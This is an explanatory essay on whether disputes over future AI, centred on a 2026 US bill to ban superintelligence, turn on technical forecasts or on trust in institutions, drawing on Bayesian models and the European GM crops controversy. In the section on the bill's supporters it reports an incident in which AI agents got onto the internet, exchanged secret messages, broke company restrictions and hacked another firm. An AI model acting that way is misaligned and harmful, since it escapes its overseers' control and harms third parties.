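# Are debates about future AI capabilities really about trust in institutions?

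## What people disagree about when they argue over future AI

Debates about future artificial intelligence (AI) concern systems that nobody has built yet, or that exist only inside the companies developing them. People disagree about what these systems will be able to do, how much harm they could cause, and what governments should do in advance. One explanation is that people forecast the technology differently. Another is that they differ in how much they trust the governments, companies and experts who would build AI, police it or report on it, and would take much the same sides whatever the forecasts. Better forecasts can settle a disagreement only if it comes from different forecasts.

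A bill in the US Congress shows how easily disagreements about AI capabilities and about trust in institutions get mixed together. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently. The term generally means AI that surpasses human reasoning, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as still theoretical. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines it as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The bill would also immediately halt work on "advanced" systems, meaning those whose training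 takes 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Another clause covers systems short of superintelligence. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the drafters define as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. They list six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

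### Supporters and opponents of the Act

The sponsors of the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence base their case on both how the technology behaves and who is in charge of it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that this happened during a safety exercise, and that the agents hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. Sanders also does not want the future in the hands of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and he and Casar complain that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised to stop if their models outpaced their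 safeguards but have done nothing meaningful to back up the promise.

A person could accept either half without the other. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, gave a forecast as his reason. Cappelletti (2026) quotes him in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* as saying that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity."

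Opponents are at least as mixed. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in a statement from ITIF (2026) that AI's benefits are already tangible "while many of the most dire risks remain speculative." His disagreement with Scholz is mostly about the technology. The one-line summary of The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, contains no forecast and describes AI as "a convenient excuse to call for greater government control". President Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight, and at the United Nations he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But he can hardly think the technology trivial, since he also said there that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." He may be closer to Sanders than Castro is on how powerful the technology is.

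Some people fit neither camp. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needs an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nevertheless opposes the bill. He considers a permanent, unilateral ban too broad and worries that it would leave room for "authoritarians to play games with the rules." The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio has a much lower opinion of the technology. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, calls the evidence of a path to human-level AI flimsy, though he wrote in October 2025, before most of the events that Sanders and Casar cite. He still wants safety rules because he distrusts corporate power, and he complains that people who talk about laws to stop AI from controlling society avoid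 the question of how AI companies might control it.

So a person's position on the Act reveals rather little about the reasons behind it. Sorting out the reasons takes a few definitions.

### Capabilities, beliefs, risk and trust

A *hypothetical capability* is something people already propose to regulate even though the technology cannot yet do it, or the public does not know that it can. The capacity to overthrow humanity is a clear example, but people dispute whether the capacity to automate AI research is still hypothetical. Sanders and Casar said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen argues in Reason that, by this description, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are developing now. He also cites an estimate from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast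 as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. He concedes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

The wording of the definition also affects which systems it covers. The one-page summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released before the full text, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The full text, as Stan describes it, requires a system to beat humans in most of them. Marcus published his objections on 3 September, almost three weeks before the sponsors released the full text, so some early critics and later supporters were probably arguing about somewhat different systems.

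A *technical belief* is a belief about what a technology will be able to do, when, and how it will behave. *Institutional trust* is confidence that a government, company or expert body is both able and willing to do its job. Castro makes the most technical-sounding case against the bill, but even his case relies on views about institutions in two places. His claim that the worst risks are speculative expresses a technical belief. His claim that China "will not stop developing advanced AI" if the United States does is a prediction about a government. He also says that federal agencies and AI developers already devote substantial resources to safety, which will reassure only readers who have some trust in them.

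*Perceived risk* is how much harm a person expects from a technology, and it can mix the two. Suppose two people both say that advanced AI worries them a great deal. One expects that models will learn to evade any shutdown command. The other expects mediocre, brittle software and thinks that companies will sell it for jobs it cannot do, which is roughly Salvaggio's fear. A pollster who asks only how worried they are will record the same answer twice. (A simple formula can combine technical belief and trust in a single estimate of harm, but nobody can run it backwards and recover the two parts from the total.)

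Technical beliefs can also depend on trust. Hardly anyone can test a frontier model personally, so most people's beliefs about AI rely on *source trust*, meaning confidence that whoever reports a technical fact reports it correctly. A person can believe a company's reports without trusting it to govern itself. Sanders's evidence that AI is slipping out of control is largely that the companies' leaders say so, but he concludes that the same leaders must not write their own rules.

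### Which institution, and trusted to do what

Trusting an institution means trusting both its competence and its motives, and people often doubt one without doubting the other. Sanders and Casar question OpenAI's competence when they note that it took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. They also question the companies' motives when they say the companies are racing ahead despite their promises. Critics of the government also divide between these two doubts. Marcus thinks the proposal is naive about how hard it is to measure AI against human performance, so he doubts that its drafters know how to write a workable test. The Patriot Post questions Sanders's motives, saying he wants control and has found a pretext.

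These doubts call for different remedies. The bill would set up an advisory board of AI experts, which might reassure someone who thinks officials lack expertise, but not someone who thinks they want power for its own sake. That person would presumably ask for narrow powers, an expiry date or review by the courts. Doubts about competence can even favour a stricter law. A licensing system requires officials to judge each new model well, whereas a flat ban requires less judgement if the line between what is banned and what is allowed is easy to draw. Marcus's point about measurement is that this line is not easy to draw.

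Which institution a person has in mind matters just as much. Distrust of AI companies is a reason to want regulation, since the alternative is to rely on the companies' restraint. Casar makes this argument in Roll Call, where he says that voluntary commitments based on a firm's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry." Someone who also distrusts government has a reason to oppose regulation, so which way she leans depends on which of the two she thinks is worse.

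A general question about "trust in institutions" therefore obscures differences in which institutions people trust. Suppose one voter trusts the government but not the AI companies, and another trusts the companies but not the government. Their average trust in the two institutions is the same, but other things being equal, the first will support the Act and the second will oppose it. Trust in foreign governments also matters. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, reject a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement, and how much they would value such an agreement presumably depends on whether they expect China to keep it.

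### Three meanings of "proxy"

People who say that a debate about AI is "really" about trust are treating stated positions on the technology as a *proxy*, meaning that something else, here trust in institutions, explains why those positions differ between people. That claim can mean three different things.

The claim that debates about future AI are really about trust can mean that trust replaces technical belief. Someone with no idea whether a model could automate AI research might distrust Sanders, who is proposing the ban, or his new department, and so conclude that the danger must be exaggerated. No discovery about computers would change her mind, even though she would sound as if she were making a claim about them.

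The claim that these debates are about trust can also mean that trust is one proper input among several. The new department would have the power to approve AI systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Whether the department should have these powers depends partly on how well it would use them. Someone who asks about this is raising a second question, not avoiding the technical one.

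The remaining possibility is that trust in institutions and opinions of AI both come from one general feeling. A person who dislikes AI may say that it is dangerous, that the companies are dishonest and that regulators are neglecting their job, all because of that dislike. Her distrust and her opinion of AI would then go together even though neither caused the other.

A survey showing that people who distrust AI companies support a ban more strongly would fit all three meanings. To tell the meanings apart, a researcher has to change one thing at a time and ask people separately what they expect AI to do and whether they support the ban. One randomly chosen group might read that a Cabinet department would enforce the ban and another that an independent scientific body would, while the description of the AI stays the same. Other groups might read different test results about what the AI can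 do, from a source they all believe. The three meanings then lead to different predictions.

| What trust is doing | Change only the regulator | Change only the technical evidence | Change only how much people like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing technical belief | Support changes, and the forecast changes with it | Little changes | Little changes |
| Serving as one input | Support changes; the forecast stays put | Forecast and support both change | Little changes |
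| Expressing a general feeling | Little changes | Little changes, unless the news alters the feeling | Trust, forecast and support change together |

The most telling result is whether people's forecasts change when only the regulator does. Who enforces a law has very little bearing on whether an AI model can design a virus. If people's answers about the virus still change, they are basing them partly on trust when they should be using evidence.

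Real experiments will give less clear results than the table shows. It is hard to make people like AI more without also telling them something about it. Different people may also fit different rows, so an average over all of them could weakly match every row. Following the same people over several years helps test the general-feeling reading, because trust that someone reported before hearing of a technology cannot result from disliking it, though it could still result from disliking new technology in general.

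Reactions to proposed AI rules occasionally come close to testing whether people disagree about institutions or about forecasts. Marcus approvingly quotes Anthony Aguirre's proposal to let developers build more powerful systems only after showing "a capable independent authority" that they can control them. Marcus's view of AI is the same in both cases, but his verdict changes with the design of the rule, as one would expect if it depended partly on institutions. These are his stated reasons, though, and they may not be the ones that move him. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might back it. If opponents of the full Act did so, they probably objected to its breadth or to the new department rather than to the forecast behind it, although a shorter bill would differ from the Act in several ways at once.

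### Four explanations of the disagreement

Four views compete to explain disputes of this kind, and they make different predictions about what would change people's minds.

- Disputes about a new technology are at bottom disputes about the institutions that develop and oversee it, so that someone who objects to a product may really be objecting to the company selling it or the agency approving it.
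- Values shape factual beliefs: according to the theory of *cultural cognition*, people fit their beliefs about risk to the values of the groups they belong to, and an egalitarian and a libertarian could read the same report on AI and come away further apart.
- Trust follows the verdict, in that people first decide whether they like a technology and then trust whichever companies, regulators and experts seem to agree with them.
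- People respond to the risk they see, and would change their position on a law like the Sanders-Casar bill if they came to believe that AI was more dangerous, or less, than they had thought.

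## How trust and technical belief combine in a view on regulation

Whichever of those four views is right, anyone deciding whether to back a rule has to combine a guess about the technology with a guess about the people in charge of it. A short formula makes it easier to see where each guess goes. A person should support a rule if

c × (h0 − h1) × L > K

Here c is the chance that the hypothetical capability arrives. If it does arrive, h0 is the chance that it leads to disaster without the rule, and h1 is the chance that it does so with the rule in force. L is the size of the loss in a disaster. K is the cost of the rule, which includes the benefits people give up and whatever harm officials do by abusing the power it grants them. The left side is the expected loss that the rule prevents. (For an outright ban like the Sanders-Casar bill, c means the chance that somebody could build the system,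 and h1 has to cover the possibility that somebody builds it anyway.)

Someone who trusts OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back a dangerous model will set h0 lower than someone who thinks they would release it, though h0 also depends on a technical belief about whether the model would obey its operators. Doubts about government officials' competence mostly raise h1, because a less competent regulator prevents fewer disasters, while doubts about their motives mostly raise K.

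Most of the arguments over the bill can be expressed in the formula's terms. Castro's claim that China would carry on regardless raises h1, since an American rule does little about a Chinese disaster. The Patriot Post's suspicion that Sanders wants control amounts to a large K. Scholz's forecast of catastrophe combines a high c with a high h0. Salvaggio is harder to place because the formula handles one capability at a time, and the harm he fears comes from companies and products that already exist, so c is already 1 for that harm.

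It also simplifies. K probably grows with c, for instance, because forbidding a useful capability costs more if it was really on its way.

### Three people and one rule

Suppose L is 100 and K is 2, so the rule costs a fiftieth of what the disaster would. Three people choose different values for the other numbers.

| Person | c | h0 | h1 | Expected loss prevented | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
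| A | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 3.0 | Supports |
| B | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.5 | Opposes |
| C | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.6 | Opposes |

Person A thinks that the capability is as likely as not to arrive, and that the regulator would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 4%. Person B shares A's technical beliefs but thinks the regulator would be nearly useless. Person C trusts the regulator as much as A does but thinks the capability is unlikely to arrive.

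B and C vote the same way, but different evidence would change their votes. B would switch if h1 fell below 0.06, perhaps because the agency had built up a good record of inspections. News about the capability's arrival would not change B's vote, because even if the capability arrived tomorrow and c rose to 1, B's figure would still be only 1. C would switch if c rose above one third, but a flawless regulator, with h1 at zero, would not be enough because it would bring C's figure only to 1. Better predictions of AI progress might therefore change C's vote but would not change B's.

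Because the terms multiply, trust in the regulator matters more to people who expect the capability. Replacing B's useless regulator with the one A believes in is worth 2.5 at a c of 0.5, and only 0.5 at a c of 0.1. (For the same reason, a disagreement between two people who differ on both points does not split neatly into a trust part and a technical part.)

The size of the loss can outweigh every other factor. With L at 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, B gets 5, C gets 6, and all three support the rule. This may be why people who think of AI disaster as human extinction are often impatient with arguments about whether an agency would be any good. Their opponents can reply that K might be enormous too, if the power to ban a technology ends up in the wrong hands.

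### How trust reaches the forecast

B's distrust of the regulator left c alone. Distrust of a source can change c, because most people's forecasts rest on other people's reports.

Take two readers who both put the chance that a model has some dangerous capability at 0.2. A report then comes out that it does. Both readers think that if the capability were real, there was a 90% chance of such a report. They disagree about false alarms. The trusting reader thinks there was a 10% chance of this report even if the capability were not real, and the suspicious reader puts that chance at 80%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the chance of a true alarm by the chance of any alarm:

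- Trusting reader: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69
- Suspicious reader: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22

If both readers share A's views about the developers, the regulator and the costs, each gets a figure of 1.2 before the report and opposes the rule. Afterwards, the trusting reader gets about 4.2 and supports it, while the suspicious reader gets 1.3 and still opposes it. They now disagree on the technical question only because they trust the source to different degrees, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. With these numbers, anyone who puts the false-alarm rate below 45% comes to support the rule after reading the report.

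A reader who distrusts a company might expect it to exaggerate what its models can do to impress investors, or to conceal it to keep regulators away. If she suspects concealment, she might think there is a 20% chance that the company would admit to a real danger and a 2% chance that it would announce an imaginary one. If the company then raises the alarm, her estimate of the probability of danger rises from 0.2 to 0.71, slightly above the trusting reader's. If it announces that all is well, her estimate falls only to 0.17. Sanders reasons roughly like this when he takes the companies' warnings seriously but dismisses their promises.

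### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Almost nobody outside the leading companies can check how much today's models speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Schlangen cited, is an attempt to do so from inside one of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

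The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of model capabilities. METR estimates that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

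Anthropic then redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Outsiders therefore have some published figures, which are compatible with anything from hardly any acceleration to almost a tripling, and METR's word that the redacted evidence points to about a doubling. They have even less evidence about AI's role. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is behind most of the continuing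 speed-up.

Outsiders have some reason to trust METR, which took no payment from Anthropic and was willing to contradict the company in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", but acknowledged in a private version of the same report that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR probably wouldn't have published that finding if it had wanted only to please Anthropic.

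But METR depends on AI companies for access to their models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), and Anthropic supplied tokens for this assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If his account is accurate, it counts against the suspicion that people who look for dangerous acceleration for a living tend to find it.

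Even someone who trusts METR completely has to trust Anthropic a little, since the data came from Anthropic. Cotra's cross-check has the same problem. By her arithmetic, AI can double the overall pace of progress only if it speeds up human researchers about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. The two figures are consistent, but both originated at Anthropic. Newspaper readers are a further step removed from the data. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and omits the limitation to well-specified tasks.

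Cotra and Mowshowitz both accept METR's finding, but Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes to his views because he already believed most of it. Similarly, a reader who trusts a source as much as the trusting reader above, but starts from 0.8 instead of 0.2, ends at 0.97, a rise of 17 percentage points instead of 49. So when a person barely changes her mind after a report, a researcher who records only the change can't tell whether she distrusts the source or already agreed with it.

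### Why the same evidence can drive people apart

Both readers in the calculation moved upward, though one hardly moved. Sometimes two people read the same thing and move in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) proved in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this can be rational, though many psychologists have regarded it as plainly irrational.

Evidence raises a person's belief in a hypothesis if she thinks the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If two people agree on both likelihoods, their beliefs must move in the same direction, however far apart they start. But a third factor often affects the evidence too, and people can disagree about it. Jern and colleagues give the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning, but one thinks Smith is playing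 white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a classic 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both camps became more convinced of their original views. This is usually explained as bias, but Jern and colleagues offer another explanation. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and also 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that if the experts are right, studies will usually reach the correct answer, and that if they are wrong, prejudice will make the results no better than coin tosses. A split result is roughly what she would expect if the experts were wrong, whereas if they were right, the two studies would probably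 have agreed. Her confidence that the death penalty deters crime therefore rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob, whose beliefs mirror hers, goes from 20% to about 12%.

The same thing can happen with AI. Someone who believes that companies claim capabilities their models lack and hide the ones they have might think there is a 30% chance that a company would announce a dangerous capability if it were real, and an 80% chance if it were not. If she and the trusting reader both start out thinking the capability is 20% likely to be real, the announcement lowers her estimate to 9% and raises the trusting reader's to 69%.

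Accidents can divide people too. In a 1991 study that Jern and colleagues discuss, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained, and afterwards each side was surer of its view. A contained breakdown reassures someone who expects breakdowns and expects safeguards to catch them, but it worries someone who thinks a safe plant has none. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July could easily divide people in the same way.

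Still, a proof that people can rationally move apart does not show that they usually do. Jern and colleagues filled in the probabilities at random for the kinds of situation that allow polarisation, and only about 5% to 12% of trials produced it. They also do not claim that the people in the death penalty experiment reasoned like Alice and Bob, only that the results cannot rule it out.

Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, went further and estimated the probabilities from data. They surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians and told some of them, chosen at random, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. People who saw this message estimated agreement at 91% on average, compared with 57% among those who did not. In Australia, the message increased acceptance of human-caused warming, most of all among supporters of free markets. Among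 the strongest American supporters of free markets, acceptance and trust in climate scientists both fell.

Cook and Lewandowsky then fitted a model like Jern's to the answers. For people who distrust the scientists and reject human-caused warming, they estimated the perceived chance that scientists would publicly agree humans were warming the planet even if it were false. This chance, in effect a false-alarm rate, was 0.84 in the American sample, close to the suspicious reader's 80%, and 0.48 in the Australian sample.

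The evidence for the backfire itself is weaker. The message had small effects compared with those of people's existing views about markets. The difference in pattern between the two countries narrowly missed statistical significance on one measure of climate belief (p = 0.06) and narrowly reached it on another (p = 0.04). Cook and Lewandowsky also cite an American experiment in which a similar message moved conservatives more than liberals, and in the intended direction. The 0.84 comes from fitting a model to people's answers, not from asking them how likely scientists were to fake a consensus.

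Dorst's *Rational Polarization* identifies a limit on all explanations of this kind, including those based on trust. On standard Bayesian assumptions, a rational person cannot predict which way her own opinion will move. The trusting reader sees a 26% chance of an alarm, which would take her to 0.69, and a 74% chance of no alarm, which would take her to about 0.03. The weighted average is 0.2, where she started. If she could foresee that a year of reading about AI would leave her more worried whatever the articles said, she should be more worried already. Yet people's opinions often do drift predictably, for instance towards those of the people around them. Dorst thinks that even this can be rational, but only if one gives up part of the standard theory. Source trust can therefore explain why METR's assessment divided its readers, but it cannot by itself explain why someone's views on AI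 move steadily in a direction her friends could have predicted.

### When trust is a mistake

A suspicious reader who assumes a false-alarm rate of 80% can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much a warning should change her belief, but not to check whether 80% is a sensible figure. Cook and Lewandowsky leave open whether it is rational to expect a faked consensus. The reader needs some grounds for expecting one, such as a record of earlier alarms that came to nothing or a motive for exaggeration. It is a mistake to let trust change a technical belief in any way other than through evidence.

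One check on a reader's view is whether she treats welcome and unwelcome news from the same source alike. METR announced on the same day that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and that the company's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe. A reader who quotes the reassuring finding and dismisses the alarming one should explain why. She may have a good reason, since METR's reassurances deserve extra weight if it leans towards alarm, but otherwise she is just choosing the conclusion she prefers.

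Trust in developers can also affect c without any reports, because developers decide what to build. Someone who thinks the leading companies are reckless can reasonably expect dangerous capabilities to arrive sooner. A regulator's quality has much less to do with when they arrive. Suppose B, who thinks the regulator is useless, is so irritated by the proposed rule that her c falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Psychologists call this solution aversion, which means doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy, and they have tested for it in experiments.

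At first the slip doesn't change B's vote. The figure drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and B opposes the rule either way. The slip matters if someone later reforms the agency until it is as good as A believes. Had B left c alone, the figure would then be 3 and B would support the rule. With c at 0.1 it is only 0.6, so B still opposes the rule after the original objection has gone. People who want a rule can make the opposite mistake and talk themselves into a higher c because they want the AI companies under control.

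An experimenter who tests for this error by changing only the regulator and seeing whether forecasts change could mistake source trust for the error. If people read that an independent scientific body wants the power to police AI, they may reasonably infer that scientists have seen something alarming. To rule this out, the experimenter has to make clear that the body enforcing the rule had no part in proposing it or in assessing the danger.

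## The view that disputes about new technology are about institutions: GM crops

The first of the four views is that disputes about a technology are really disputes about the institutions behind it. Much of the evidence for this view comes from Europe's long dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. Ingredients from GM soya and maize reached European shops in 1996, and within three years GM food had become one of the British government's biggest problems. Many scientists and officials blamed the opposition on public ignorance, but Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, thought they had misunderstood what people were asking.

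Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, argues that officials reduced the issue of GM farming to whether the products were safe. Anyone who sees it that way and believes the safety tests has to conclude that opponents have their facts wrong. When explaining the facts did not win people over, Wynne says, scientists blamed the opposition on other kinds of public ignorance, such as not understanding how science works, what GM crops could do for the hungry, or the good motives of the people developing them.

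He writes that the public "is ignorant, but this is not a cause of 'mistrust'!" In his account, people assume that any new technology will have effects nobody foresaw. A risk assessment covers only the effects that somebody thought of, so an official who cites one in reply to worries about surprises has not addressed them. Most people want the authorities to admit that surprises are possible and to have a plan for them, and they want a say in what the technology is for, but they do not conclude that the technology should stop.

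The formula in the last section shows how someone can hold this position without being mistaken about risk. If the rule is a ban on GM food, someone who thinks GM food benefits only the companies selling it sees little loss in banning it, so her K is close to zero and even a tiny risk justifies the ban. Someone who doubts that inspectors will enforce the existing controls has a higher h0. Both could agree with the scientists about what the new gene does. Wynne's argument fits the second of the three meanings of "proxy", in which trust is a proper input to the decision.

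### The BSE crisis and a forecast from 1995

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through British cattle in the 1980s. The government played down the danger of eating beef, but in March 1996 it acknowledged that the disease had probably infected humans. GM food arrived in the shops the same year.

Wynne's research centre at Lancaster predicted in 1995 that GM food would sooner or later run into serious trouble with the public. The centre helped to bring regulators, companies and environmental groups together for three meetings, and found that none of them had confidence in the way Britain regulated GM organisms. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999), a briefing based on research funded by Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, explains the forecast on the grounds that people who cannot assess a risk themselves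 "tend instead to judge those that create the risks or regulate them." The forecast took nearly four years to come true. It was hard to get wrong because it gave no date, but the government still failed to foresee the trouble.

The briefing gives examples of what people had to judge. Monsanto, an American company that developed GM crops, had GM soya mixed with ordinary soya in the supply chain, so shoppers could hardly avoid it, and many took this as a sign of bad faith. The British advisory committees assessed products one at a time and had no remit to ask whether anybody needed them. Monsanto's own research, leaked in November 1998, found that people became more mistrustful when they heard that the government regulated GM crops. This finding resembles the experiment of changing only the regulator, although the briefing gives no figures for it.

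It also describes a study by Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer of what leading figures in the dispute disagreed about. They asked twelve people from all sides to list criteria for comparing GM crops with the alternatives, score each option and weight each criterion. The participants listed 117 criteria in total. Their final results depended more on which criteria they chose than on the scores or weights, and the official British evaluation did not cover any participant's full list. If their disagreement had been mainly about technical beliefs, the scores should have mattered most. However, twelve leading figures are a poor guide to the views of the general public.

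### The PABE focus groups

*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports a European Commission-funded study of ordinary people, known as PABE. The researchers recruited 55 focus groups, 11 each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Each group had six to eleven people who did not know one another and had no part in the GM dispute. Some groups met twice, which brought the total to 140 hours of discussion. In every country the researchers also interviewed at least 20 people involved in the dispute, including officials, scientists, company staff and campaigners, about what they thought the public believed.

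Except in Germany, recruits knew only that they would be talking about changes in food. The moderator did not mention GM organisms for the first half-hour, then introduced the term, defined it briefly and presented examples, such as maize that resists pests and sheep that produce a medicine in their milk. Near the end, the group heard typical arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental organisation.

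People in all five countries asked much the same dozen questions. They asked why anyone needed GM food, who would benefit and who had decided to develop it. They asked why nobody had told them before it reached the shops or given them a real choice about eating it. They also asked whether regulators had the power and money to stand up to large companies, and whether the controls would work in practice. Even the questions about safety were largely about whether somebody had done the job properly. People asked who had assessed the risks and how, whether anyone had looked at the long term, and how the authorities had allowed for things they could not know. They also asked what would happen if something went wrong, and who would answer for it.

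Participants answered mostly from their experience of how institutions had behaved. They often mentioned BSE, but also pesticides, nuclear technology and, in France, water pollution from pig farms in Brittany. They regarded BSE as typical of how authorities behaved. They expected authorities to insist that a product was safe, delay until a scandal forced them to act, and then write rules that people on the ground would not follow. Wynne likewise rejects the idea that the public trusted scientists until 1996.

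Marris and colleagues list ten "myths" about the public that they found among people involved in the dispute. The focus groups contradicted or qualified all ten, including these six.

| What many people involved in the dispute believed | What the researchers found in the focus groups |
|---|---|
| Ignorance of science is the main cause of the problem | Most people knew little and readily admitted it, but their main worries did not rest on false beliefs about genetics |
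| People are either for or against GM organisms | Most were ambivalent and judged some uses differently from others |
| People stopped trusting regulators because of BSE | They saw BSE as an example of how regulators normally behave |
| People demand zero risk | They took uncertainty for granted and objected when officials denied it |
| Opposition comes from ethical or political factors that have nothing to do with risk | Ethical worries overlapped with doubts about how experts had assessed the risks |
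| Sensational media manipulate the public | People allowed for bias in journalists, companies and campaigners alike |

The participants had technical beliefs too. They pointed out that GM crops would be hard to contain because bees fly from field to field, and that pests would probably evolve resistance to the new maize. They also asked whether the maize would harm other insects, a question that early official assessments had left out and experts took up later. Some of their mistrust was therefore a correct technical judgement that the experts had not examined enough.

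### GM Nation? and the surveys around it

In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate called GM Nation?, which an independent board ran through public meetings, focus groups and expert workshops. The board reported public unease, attitudes that hardened as the debate went on, and "widespread mistrust of government", according to Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust*. A parallel scientific review found no case for ruling out all GM crops but did not give them blanket approval. By early 2005 there was no immediate prospect of anyone growing GM crops commercially in Britain, and the government closed the commission that had overseen the debate.

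The public verdict was much more hostile than the scientific one, but the participants had chosen to take part and probably felt more strongly than most people. An official evaluation concluded that the debate had overstated public opposition, partly because the organisers overemphasised consensus within groups.

Two random-sample surveys, of 1,536 people in 2002 and 1,363 in 2003, give a better picture of the population. Taylor-Gooby found that answers about the government fell into two clusters, one measuring general trust in it and the other measuring scepticism, for instance whether people thought the government distorted facts in its favour or listened too much to industry. Among graduates and the middle class, more sceptical people trusted the government less, but among working-class and less educated people, the more sceptical tended to trust it slightly more.

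Taylor-Gooby's explanation is that people who feel able to challenge the government want answers before they trust it, while people who feel they have no say may doubt it but trust it anyway because they have no alternative. Wynne calls something similar "as-if trust". In a survey that asked only about trust, this resignation would look like confidence. The class difference also qualifies PABE's finding that people used much the same arguments everywhere, since two groups can share arguments but weigh them differently.

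Trust in scientists depended heavily on who funded them. In 2004, 69% of people trusted scientists in general to tell the truth. Net trust, the percentage who trustedScientists minus the percentage who distrusted them, was +44 points for those funded by medical charities, +13 for those funded by environmental groups, −27 for those funded by the government and −33 for those funded by industry. A general dislike of science cannot explain differences this large.

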